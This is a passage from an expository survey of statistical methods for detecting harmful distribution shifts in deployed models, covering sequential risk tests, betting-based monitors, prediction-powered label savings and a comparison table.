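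The detector can also cost more than it saves when shifts are rare. Suppose its TPR and TNR are both 0.75 and its false alarms are unrelated to the network's errors. If no images are shifted, the average cost rises from about $1,430 without the detector to about $1,560 with it, because the doctor examines a quarter of the patients by hand.

The list of outcomes leaves out patients who have no polyp, and it counts a badly drawn outline as a missed polyp even though the doctor might still notice the polyp. A hospital would have to correct both problems before using the tree to make decisions.

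### Alarms with a guaranteed false alarm rate

The event tree estimates accuracy but gives no limit on how often that estimate will cause a false alarm. Sequential tests provide such a limit by using some correct answers that become available after the network produces its output. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduced this approach, and later researchers built on it.

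Operators want to check the error rate continually, but as with the fairness monitors, every check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated continuous checking with an ordinary confidence bound, which is designed for a single check, and set its permitted failure rate at 10 per cent. The actual failure rate soon exceeded that limit. Dividing the 10 per cent among all the checks would restore the guarantee but make real deterioration much harder to detect.

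They instead use a lower bound $L_t$ that holds at all times simultaneously. Before release, developers use labelled data to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the network's normal error rate. During use, the monitor updates $L_t$, a lower bound on the average error rate since release, and raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. If the average error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the operator chooses. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual ones, provided the inputs are independent.

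The labels can arrive late, but the test may need many of them. Suppose the wildlife network's normal error rate is 0.09, its upper bound is 0.115 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, so the limit is 0.165. If the error rate rises to 0.21, an ordinary one-sided 95 per cent bound typically needs about 220 labelled images to exceed the limit, and a bound that holds at all times needs more.

In return, the test raises no alarm for harmless shifts in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and gave it corrupted ones. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although to a person this looks like the least harmful of the corruptions. With foggy photographs, only the densest fog consistently did so. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar images might have raised alarms for all the corruptions and all the levels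 of fog.

Like a fairness monitor that covers the whole run, the test reacts slowly to change, because it averages over the whole period since release.

### Testing the current error rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the error rate at each moment instead. Their method works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit $\varepsilon$. If $z_i$ is 1 when output $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the wealth after $t$ outputs is

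$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier outputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a constant bet of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly at the limit, the average factor is

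$$0.1\times 2.8 + 0.9\times 0.8 = 1,$$

so the gambler can't expect to gain. A gambler whose wealth isn't expected to grow has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever increasing it tenfold, which is why an alarm at a wealth of 10 guarantees $\delta = 0.1$. If the error rate rises to 0.3 at the start, the wealth typically reaches 10 within 15 to 20 outputs. Three errors in a row are enough to take it from 1 to 22.

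If the bets were constant, a long period of good performance would reduce the gambler's wealth to almost nothing, and the gambler would have to recover the losses before detecting a shift. Timans and colleagues therefore stop betting while the measured error rate is below the limit, and they can calculate the bets from recent outputs only. Their analysis still suggests that detection is slower when a shift comes late.

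This test assumes that the correct answer arrives after every decision. In experiments with photographs, satellite images from different years and readings from a ship's gas turbine, it reacted faster than the other methods that limit false alarms. Comparing the measured average directly with the limit sometimes gave an alarm sooner, but gave more false alarms. Timans and colleagues monitored many possible settings of a decision threshold at once, and their guarantee applies to each setting separately, so an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting has not yet triggered an alarm has no overall guarantee.

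### Using fewer labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for labels by having a second model guess the missing ones. Let $\tilde z$ be 1 if the network disagrees with the second model and 0 otherwise. From $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled inputs, they estimate the error rate as

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde z_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\tilde z_i).$$

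Suppose the network and the second model disagree on 15 per cent of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images they disagree 16 times, but the network is wrong 21 times. Disagreement understates the error rate on the labelled images by 5 points, so the estimate for the unlabelled images is 20 per cent. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the labelled images correct its bias. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, and Zhang and colleagues adjust how much weight its guesses get.

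They then apply a test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of guarantee. Each time step in their main experiments supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. When they gradually added noise to photographs, the average error rate exceeded the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test using only the labelled inputs at about step 800. For a small language model answering increasingly difficult questions, the error rate exceeded the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

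The saving is therefore modest, about 40 labels for the photographs and 30 for the questions. The alarm came sooner when the second model guessed better, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest model tested. These delays also depend on a permissive setting that allows a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a 1 per cent chance would have to wait longer for the alarm.

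*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a sequential test that needs no labels during use. The test was designed for networks that keep adjusting themselves to new inputs, and its reported delays are not much longer than those of a test with labels. In the noisy-photograph experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, a label-free test of this kind raised no alarm.

| Method | Labels during use | What it measures | Limit on false alarms |
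|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | none | recent accuracy | none |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | some, possibly late | average error rate since release | yes |
| Timans and colleagues | one for every decision | current error rate | yes, for each setting separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | one input in 16 in the main experiments | average error rate since release | yes |
| *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* | none | error rate, through a surrogate | only if an assumption about the surrogate holds |

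Checking that last assumption requires labelled inputs from the conditions of use. An operator can calculate the event tree's estimate without labels, but needs labelled images from the new conditions to check whether the network's accuracy on shifted images is still 0.31.
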